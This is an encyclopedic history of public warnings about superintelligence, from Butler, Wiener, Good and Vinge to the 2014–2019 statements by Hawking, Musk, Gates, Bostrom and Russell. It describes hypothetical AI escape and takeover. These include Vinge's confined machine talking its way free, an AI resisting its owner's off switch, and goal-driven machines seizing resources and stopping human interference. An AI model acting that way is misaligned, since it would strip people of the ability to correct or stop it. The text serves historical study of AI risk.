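# Public warnings about superintelligence in the late 2010s

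## What superintelligence means, and who warned of it before 2014

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. From 2014 on, well-known physicists, entrepreneurs and philosophers, along with some AI researchers, issued public warnings about it. They feared that engineers might build a superintelligence and that people might then permanently lose control of the future. The idea was about 150 years old by then, but most earlier versions had reached small audiences. Here, a public warning means a statement to a general audience, by a named person or group, that AI may do grave harm.

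A superintelligence would pursue virtually any goal more effectively than people can, as the ecologist Salvador Pueyo notes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). It would, for example, find better drugs than the best chemists and out-argue the best lawyers. Pueyo contrasts this with machines that have beaten human champions since 1997 but have a narrow scope, such as chess programs. Human-level AI is a lower bar, since it need only do most intellectual work about as well as people. A firm could use such a program as a bookkeeper and retrain it as a paralegal a month later.

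An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized process in which an AI able to improve AI sets off rapid, self-reinforcing gains in capability. One system might need a year to design a better successor, and the successor only a month to design its own. An existential risk is any risk, from AI or another source, of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Examples include an asteroid large enough to kill everyone and a world dictatorship that can never fall. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop powerful AI systems. For example, the operators of a power grid might order its software to shut down and find that it has locked them out.

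Superintelligence, an intelligence explosion, loss of control and existential risk need not occur together, though people who use the terms together often assume they do. Superintelligence could arrive over decades without an explosion. People could lose control of a system that is far from superintelligent but very fast and very widely used. And a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would still pose an existential risk if the owners were tyrants.

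### From Butler's letter to Joy's essay

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, later a novelist, under the name "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines such as clocks and engines evolve as animals do, with usefulness to people in place of natural selection. Inventors were daily adding a power of self-regulation that would serve machines as intellect serves us. He expected people to end up roughly where the horse and the dog are now, kept and probably well treated, because the machines would need people to feed, repair and breed them. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved that their servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also muses in the letter about a fertile union between two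 steam engines. But he was already describing how people could lose control to machines by depending on them, even if the machines were not hostile.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, discussed the idea on 15 May 1951 on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow evening radio service. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, gives an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a broadcast on that service. Turing was one of five computing pioneers in the series. Jones found repeated reassurances in it, though not from Turing, that the work would not lead to the "electronic brains" described in newspapers. Douglas Hartree, the opening speaker, had relied on Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform. Turing answered that we may give a machine its orders without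 knowing their consequences.

*Mocking AI Panic*, an essay on the scares of the 2010s, quotes him as saying that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" and as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". He returned to thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a discussion programme on the BBC's Home Service. The only review of the May broadcast that Jones could find was by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it a misuse of words, not because it frightened him.

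Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how people could lose control of a machine, first in a lecture in December 1959 and then in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He cited an existing checkers program that reviewed its won and lost games, adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of the board, and could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued that the designer of such a machine no longer follows the stages by which it reaches its conclusions, and may not understand them until long after it has finished the task. Because the machine works so fast, the designer will not know that something is going wrong in time to stop it. Wiener concluded that the builders had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and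 not merely a colorful imitation of it."

One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns from war games when to press the button in a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Either machine could do this harm without being cleverer than a person in general, as long as it was fast and its builders got the goal slightly wrong. Wiener's warning therefore applies even if human-level AI is a long way off. He also worried about cleverer machines, and compared their owners to a Roman who wants his Greek slave to be both brilliant and obedient.

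The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote as an enthusiast. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", by which he meant a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

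That proviso, half a sentence long, is the warning. The step before it has a gap, because even if a machine could design a better one, each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress might not keep speeding up. Good (1962) had wanted only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. He thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not. He also expected it to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that forecast has held up better, since the AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks.

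Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, rejected Good's proviso. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre that a machine of Good's kind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would fail, comparing it to being locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. He used the same reasoning against legal bans, which he said merely ensured that someone else would build the machine first. He counted human extinction among the possible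 outcomes.

Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not ended as of 2026. He expected people to see symptoms first, including technological unemployment, the lasting loss of work because machines do it more cheaply, as automation spread to higher and higher-level jobs. Later writers often treated worry about jobs as a rival to worry about superintelligence, rather than connecting the two as Vinge did. Unlike many forecasters, he also described what would happen if he was wrong. Growth in hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines.

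Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published his warning, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), in *Wired*. He dated his unease to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was optimistic about the same technologies. Machine intelligence was only part of Joy's subject. The Register (2000) summarised his main concern as destructive self-replication through genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He added to the older warnings by saying that accidents and abuses of these technologies were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups", as quoted in a news report in the archive of IATP, a farm and trade policy institute.

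Joy proposed that people abandon these lines of research. The replies resembled arguments made in the next decade's debates. Specialists resented that his eminence in another field had won him a hearing in theirs. Kurzweil (2000) observed that the warnings were not entirely new and had attracted attention because of Joy's credibility. A philosopher's rejoinder, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, praised his courage but accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about the existing thinking on future technologies.

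### Institutes, and a panel that was not persuaded

Lectures and essays like these depended on one person's interest, but before 2014 three organisations began to employ people to work on the problem. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from Good's argument. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Future of Humanity Institute was founded at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book started the next round of publicity. Cambridge followed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studied other threats to humanity alongside AI.

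Once permanent staff were working on the question, they framed it in a consistent way. Pueyo complains that most of this literature attributes a hostile superintelligence to a failure to specify or program its goals properly, which makes the work ahead technical and leaves out the economic and political system in which companies develop AI. Wiener's bottle factory can already be read that way, although Wiener himself had war and business competition in mind.

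AI researchers took up the subject themselves in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, commissioned a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's page on the *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

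The interim report by the panel's two chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. Other groups named some of these challenges, including the possible use of machine learning in computer viruses by criminals or hostile governments, and the possible difficulty of assigning legal liability when an autonomous system did costly damage. The chairs also rejected a full parallel with the biologists' 1975 meeting, which took place amid a moratorium and a rush of discoveries, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

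This is good evidence of what a group of leading researchers believed in 2009, but weaker evidence that they were right, because Horvitz and Selman give no reasons for the scepticism apart from the remark about slow progress. The panel was also less dismissive than its headline finding suggests. Its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The recommendation to reassure the public about such an event is a little odd, given that some members thought it had not been properly defined.

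### Neural networks return

About five years after the remark about slow progress, Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion* described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist to its members, but said that progress now appeared to be accelerating dramatically. He gave no figure for how many had changed their minds, but as co-chair of the sceptical panel he was well placed to notice.

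Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had built methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply perception, but nothing had. He described even Stanley, the 2005 driverless car he credits to Thrun, as driving "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to all those older methods.

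Deep learning had made the difference. The technique trains neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units, by adjusting the strength of the connections against large numbers of examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Selman dated the core ideas to the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that hardly anyone had seen this coming and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks in the meantime. This suggests some caution about the field's confidence in its forecasts, including sceptical ones. Much remained unsolved. Selman borrowed an example from Etzioni, a sentence about a large ball that crashed right through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". To understand it, a machine had to work out whether the ball or the table was made of Styrofoam.

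Companies were investing in AI as these results appeared. Selman listed Google, Facebook and Baidu as companies with a commercial interest in AI on a scale the field had never seen. Early in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders had set out to build general-purpose AI. Vinge had asked his audience to extrapolate from trends in computer hardware, but a journalist in 2014 could write about software that recognised faces and Google's purchase of a laboratory that aimed to build human-level AI.

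## The public warnings of 2014 to 2019 and who issued them

In April 2014, when the film *Transcendence* opened with Johnny Depp as an AI researcher, four scientists used the occasion to argue in print that machines far cleverer than people deserved serious attention. Over the next five and a half years, a small number of famous people repeated that message in books, interviews, tweets and speeches. The table lists thirteen of the best-known statements, eight of which involved Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, or the physicist Stephen Hawking. Vladimir Putin's remark was not a warning about superintelligence, but the table includes it because Musk replied to it with a warning.

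| Date | Speaker | Occupation | Venue | Hazard named | Remedy asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek | Three physicists and a computer scientist | *Huffington Post*, then *The Independent* | Autonomous weapons, economic dislocation, later an AI that nobody can control | Serious research on the risks |
| Summer 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | *Superintelligence*, a book | A superintelligence that acts against human interests | Work on how to control it before it exists |
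| 3 August 2014 | Elon Musk | Entrepreneur | Twitter | Superintelligence, "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Great care |
| 24 October 2014 | Elon Musk | Entrepreneur | Question session at MIT | AI as probably the biggest existential threat | Perhaps national and international oversight |
| 2 December 2014 | Stephen Hawking | Physicist | BBC interview | An AI that redesigns itself and supersedes people | None |
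| 11 January 2015 | Future of Life Institute, with over 70 first signatories | Mostly AI researchers | Open letter | "Potential pitfalls" | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
| 28 January 2015 | Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | Reddit | Superintelligence, some decades after machines take over many jobs | Good management of the change in jobs |
| 15 July 2017 | Elon Musk | Entrepreneur | National Governors Association | A risk to the existence of civilisation, and job losses | Regulation before harm occurs |
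| September 2017 | Vladimir Putin | President of Russia | Talk to students | One country's monopoly of AI | Sharing the technology |
| September 2017 | Elon Musk | Entrepreneur | Twitter | A world war over superiority in AI | None |
| November 2017 | Stephen Hawking | Physicist | Web Summit, Lisbon | AI as possibly the worst event in the history of civilisation | Good practice and early preparation |
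| 2018 | Henry Kissinger | Former US Secretary of State | *The Atlantic* | Reliance on AI whose conclusions people cannot explain | A presidential commission |
| 2019 | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist | *Human Compatible*, a book | Machines that pursue wrongly stated objectives | Machines that remain unsure what people want |

### One article under two headlines

The four scientists first published their article in the *Huffington Post*, an American news site, as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). Hawking, a cosmologist at Cambridge, was by far the best known of them. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in 2004. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only AI researcher among them and had co-written a leading textbook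 on the subject.

They listed the hazards from nearest to most distant. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation, and in the long term people might be unable to control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on these questions outside a few non-profit institutes, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. They ended by telling readers to ask themselves what they could do now, but did not suggest any specific actions.

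A few people noticed this first version. A personal blog reposted the opening on 22 April and remarked that Hawking rarely co-wrote opinion pieces, especially about blockbusters. Wei quoted the ending in a blog post, *We should take Skynet seriously*, named after the computer network that turns on people in the *Terminator* films. MIT News listed the article among press mentions of the university's staff, describing Tegmark as its co-author without mentioning Hawking.

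*The Independent*, a British national newspaper, ran the piece on Thursday 1 May. The new headline began with Hawking's name, followed by the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" Below it was a warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. The text had hardly changed. It omitted the word "small" before "non-profit institutes", a phrase addressed to scientists, industrialists and generals, and the detail that an imaginary alien civilisation announces its arrival by text message.

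This time other outlets picked it up. A trade magazine for engineers covered it as *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. Mysterious Universe's *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Humanity's Worst Mistake?* (2014) credited the words to Hawking alone and observed that "the international press listened". In October The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* likewise called it "his essay" and recalled that it had attracted attention in the spring. As the article spread, coverage stopped mentioning the co-authors, who included the only AI researcher among the four.

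Hawking had been an author from the start and the argument was the same, so the article probably did better the second time because of the headline, the newspaper or both. The headline is the likelier cause, since the *Huffington Post* was one of the busiest news sites in the United States. But nobody tested the effect of changing only the name in the headline, and the article may have done better in its second week because more people had seen the film.

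### Bostrom's book and Musk's remarks

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* that summer. Much of the book is about what he calls the control problem, which is how people could keep a superintelligence from acting against their interests. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said he wanted to break this problem into smaller ones, because people could agree that superintelligent machines might be risky and still have no idea how to do academic research on the subject. He also wanted to give a more realistic picture of humanity's future, so that people could decide more wisely where to direct scarce research and attention.

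Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a long academic book, but it reached readers outside academia. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that the book had "struck a nerve", perhaps because everyday technology was starting to show something like intelligent reasoning. His supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important, and Bill Gates recommended it during a talk in China.

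Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British newspapers, found that *The Guardian* had quoted Bostrom's comparison of people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". Nerlich noted that the bomb is a frequent metaphor in this coverage.

On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk told his Twitter followers that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

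The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that users had shared or favourited the first tweet thousands of times. East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) said the book was due for US release on 1 September, so for a month many American readers knew Bostrom's argument only through Musk's short tweet making a comparison with nuclear weapons.

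Musk made his other well-known remark of that year on 24 October, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department (Live Science, *Elon Musk*). He took questions for about an hour, mostly about space travel, according to an account that Payne (2014) relayed in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event*. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter AI and whether it was close to being ready.

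Musk's answer, as transcribed in The Daily Dot, was cautious except for one image. He said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be regulatory oversight, "maybe" at both the national and international level, to keep anyone from doing something very foolish. He then said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and described the man in the stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

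Headline writers focused on Musk's comparison of artificial intelligence to summoning a demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", even though his answer included "if I had to guess", "probably" and "maybe". The comparison does sound certain, because in the stories Musk had in mind the demon always gets out. A reader who remembered only that part would have thought he was making a stronger claim than he did in the sentences before it.

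### Hawking on the BBC and Gates on Reddit

Hawking's most quoted sentence was also an answer to a question about something else. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and in late 2014 he was trying a new system from Intel. It included software from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he thought and suggested the next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December, when an interviewer asked him about the upgrade, he replied that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

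Hawking's reason was that a full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and "would be superseded". This is Good's intelligence explosion without Good's proviso that the machine be docile. Hawking did not say how likely it was, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it.

The BBC also sought a less gloomy view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversational program Cleverbot. He thought the computing power and algorithms needed for full AI were a long way off, but he expected it in the next few decades. He said people could not know whether a machine cleverer than themselves would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. He was betting that AI would be a positive force, and believed that people would stay in charge of it "for a decently long time".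 The same story repeated Musk's phrase about "our biggest existential threat" but left out his "probably".

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined the public warnings on 28 January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. Users also asked him about Bitcoin and a machine that turns sewage into drinking water (The Fiscal Times, 2015). One user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed his full answer, which did not address encryption.

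Gates put himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, and thought this should be positive "if we manage it well". A few decades later, he expected them to be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and could not understand why some people were not concerned. In the same session, he talked happily about Personal Agent, a Microsoft project that would remember everything for its user and help decide what to pay attention to. Hutt (2016), in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, reported that Gates sided with Musk and Hawking again at his next session, in March 2016.

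Musk at MIT, Hawking on the BBC and Gates on Reddit had all come to talk about other things. This is some evidence that they were not running a campaign, and it helps explain why their remarks contain so little detail. It also means that journalists and members of the public had begun to routinely ask famous people about superintelligence.

### The letter of January 2015 and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute prepared its statement. On 2 January 2015 it opened a three-day meeting on AI safety in Puerto Rico, with roughly 70 researchers. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it invited no reporters so that people could speak candidly. It released *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) on 11 January, the date on Galef's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).

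The letter is short and rather dry. It describes twenty years of work on agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and lists successes in speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. It argues that a cycle has begun in which even small improvements are worth large sums of money, which attracts more investment in research. Since AI will have a growing effect on society, the letter recommends more research on making it robust and beneficial, and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It does not use the words "superintelligence", "risk", "danger" or "extinction", and it contains no request to slow down or regulate AI.

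*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the longer document attached to the open letter, has the same tone and presents its list as examples, not as a complete set. The examples include driverless cars, privacy, machine ethics and autonomous weapons, and one section deals with superintelligence. Readers could find their own subject in the list, and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, drew attention to the questions about weapons.

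*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI. Anyone could sign online, and the institute's page later showed 11,251 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in deep learning.

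Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman signed too. They had chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and the letter names that panel as a forerunner. Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence that someone feared superintelligence. An AI institute at the University of Georgia (2015) called the letter "rather modest" in its newsletter, which seems right.

The headlines around 12 January were much less modest. Statt (2015) wrote in the CNET story *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* that the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI did not grow beyond humanity's control, but the letter contains no such pledge. Gorey (2015) illustrated *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* with a robot from *Terminator* and said that the group wanted more regulation, which the letter never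 mentions.

The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is the most interesting failure, because the story itself is mostly accurate. It reports the letter's hopes for ending disease and poverty and quotes the sentence about systems doing what people want. But the headline says experts promised to restrain research, when they had asked for more of it. The story then ends with Hawking's words from December about the end of the human race, which come from a different occasion and are not in the letter.

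Other outlets did better. The news agency AFP's headline was *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* used a word from the letter itself, though it led with the most famous signatory. In *The Independent*, *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* (Griffin, 2015) correctly reported the letter's request for research on avoiding the dangers of AI, but it ran under a picture of Hawking beside the computers from the film *I, Robot*. Readers' impressions therefore depended on the outlet, but almost every version gave Hawking or Musk more prominence than the professional AI researchers.

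Popular Science responded angrily, accusing journalists of lying to their readers. It interviewed Selman, who said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and raise more immediate concerns, such as a mortgage company's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. He called an AI takeover a possible concern but "not that big of a worry for us." Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost only about superintelligence.

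But the magazine overstated its case. When Musk announced $10 million for research through the institute and spoke of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur", the magazine had to add an update conceding that its article had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The headlines misreported what the letter asked for, but they were closer to the truth about what worried some of the people behind it, who had made the letter mild enough for sceptics to sign.

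### After AlphaGo

In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors cited examples of progress that were not very frightening: self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had expected it to be another decade before a machine could beat the best players. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from playing against itself.

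At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, Musk cited AlphaGo's rise, from losing to good players to beating the champions within months, as a sign of how fast AI was improving. Journalists also linked the program to the warnings. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version that started with only the rules and no human games. Nerlich found that the *Financial Times* columnist Anjana Ahuja responded by recalling Musk's phrase from MIT and adding: "Boy, can the demon play Go."

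The match is weaker evidence about superintelligence than this suggests. AlphaGo could only play Go, a game with fixed rules in which a program can practise millions of times and the winner is always clear. A machine that ran a company or a power grid would have none of these advantages. The match did weaken the common reassurance that experts would see each advance coming, since many of them had expected this one to take years longer.

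On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reported that Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada grinned as he asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered seriously that robots would do everything better than people. He was more worried about AI as "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

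Musk dropped most of the hedges he had used at MIT. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, found him "unusually subdued", but he now called for swift and decisive government action. To support this call, he said that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned. The governors had no means of checking his claim of access. SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted his argument that AI is a rare case where governments need to be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive", because by the time they react it will be too late. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was among those who objected, according to Fortune (2017).

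In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. Musk replied on Twitter that he thought competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start the war if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win. This scenario is close to Wiener's war-game machine, and both could happen without superintelligence if governments trusted a machine with the decision.

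Hawking became a little less gloomy in his last years, or at least more balanced. In January 2016 he discussed threats in general. Slashdot's *Hawking Says Scientific Progress Is Major Source of New Threats To Humanity* summarised his view that a disaster to the planet was unlikely in any given year but nearly certain within the next thousand or ten thousand years. It gave nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses as examples. In November 2017, four months before he died, he told Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation and that nobody knew which. He called himself an optimist, and asked for good practice and preparation well in advance.

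Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, became interested in AI when he heard a conference speaker describe a program that would soon challenge Go champions. He recalled in his 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, "How the Enlightenment Ends", that he had nearly skipped the session. Kissinger admitted that he had no technical competence in AI, but he feared that societies would come to rely on machines that could not explain their conclusions, and that people would lose the habit of reasoning. He asked for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. Much of what he feared could happen with machines well below superintelligence, if people deferred to them.

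Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, five years after his article with Hawking. Engineers normally build a machine to pursue a fixed objective as well as possible. Russell argued that this becomes dangerous as machines improve, because people cannot state completely what they want, a problem Wiener had raised in 1960. He proposed building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and start out uncertain what those preferences are.

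The uncertainty should keep such a machine under control. If its owner reaches for the off switch, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop him, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell's machine would treat the attempt as evidence that the owner knows something about his own wishes that it does not, and would let him switch it off to avoid doing something he would dislike. The argument depends on the machine staying uncertain. If it became confident, rightly or wrongly, that it knew what its owner wanted, it would have much less reason to let him interfere.

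### How the warners differed

The physicists, the entrepreneurs, the philosopher, the statesman and the AI researchers meant rather different things by their warnings, but newspaper reports tended to make them sound as if they were all saying the same thing. Gates "joins" Musk and Hawking in the Quartz headline and agrees with them in Hutt's.

None of the statements described here puts a number on the danger from superintelligence. Hawking and his fellow physicists used "could" and "might", as people do when arguing that something is possible in principle. Musk went further with "probably" and "increasingly probable", though at MIT he was ranking AI against other threats, and even the largest existential threat could be unlikely. Selman would not rule out a takeover but thought the problem fit for "a few people" to study. The missing numbers matter because the appropriate remedy depends on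 the probability. A few research grants are a sensible response to a one-in-a-thousand danger but would be inadequate if the chance were one in three.

There was more agreement on timing than the tone of the warnings suggests. The 2014 article refers to "the coming decades". Gates placed the danger a few decades after a period of automation that had barely begun. Selman told Popular Science that the mainstream of his field expected human-level ability within 10 or 20 years, but only in separate skills such as speech and vision. He doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and thought the barriers might be fundamental. Musk gave the governors no date. He argued that regulators were slow, so his case for urgency could hold even if superintelligence was far away, provided governments would take as long to act.

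Most of them proposed remedies that fit their occupations. Russell and the other researchers behind the letter wanted research, and Bostrom wanted it organised around the control problem. The former Secretary of State wanted a commission. Musk's request for regulation is more surprising from an entrepreneur, and by calling AI a "rare case" he implied that he usually preferred governments to wait. He also had a private remedy in Neuralink, a company that develops connections between brains and computers, and Nerlich quotes him giving existential risk as his reason for founding it. Joy had asked researchers to stop in 2000, but none of these people did so in 2014 or 2015.

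The people who issued these warnings were also not fully independent of one another. Gates cited Musk, and Musk was recommending Bostrom. The Cambridge centre's notice about the letter lists both Hawking and Musk as advisers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found both that centre and the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had also co-founded the institute, and had written the 2014 article with Hawking and Russell. They may have sought one another out because each had reached the same conclusion alone. But a newspaper reader who counted Hawking, Musk and Gates as three separate assessments of the danger was probably counting some arguments more than once.

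## The case for warning the public early

Bostrom and Russell worked out the argument behind the warnings more carefully than anyone else. Neither put it in exactly this form, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. A machine can become very capable without acquiring good goals.
3. Almost any goal would give a very capable machine a reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
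4. People may need longer to learn how to make such a machine safe than to learn how to build it.
5. So work on safety has to start before anyone can see the danger.

This conclusion is about when to start work. People who accepted all five steps disagreed about the separate question of whether to tell the public as well.

### Why a clever machine might be dangerous

Hawking and his co-authors argued from physics that superintelligence is possible. The particles in a human brain perform computations, and no physical law prevents other arrangements of particles from performing more advanced ones. This is hard to dispute, unless one believes that human thought depends on something non-physical. It is also a weak claim, since no physical law forbids a city on Mars either. It leaves open whether engineers could find the right arrangement and how long they would need.

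In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a machine much cleverer than people would not necessarily be kinder. His orthogonality thesis held that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. A superintelligence might therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi, or about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom borrowed a human example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning his week around it.

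The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither version implies that bad goals are likely. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), does not believe that a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

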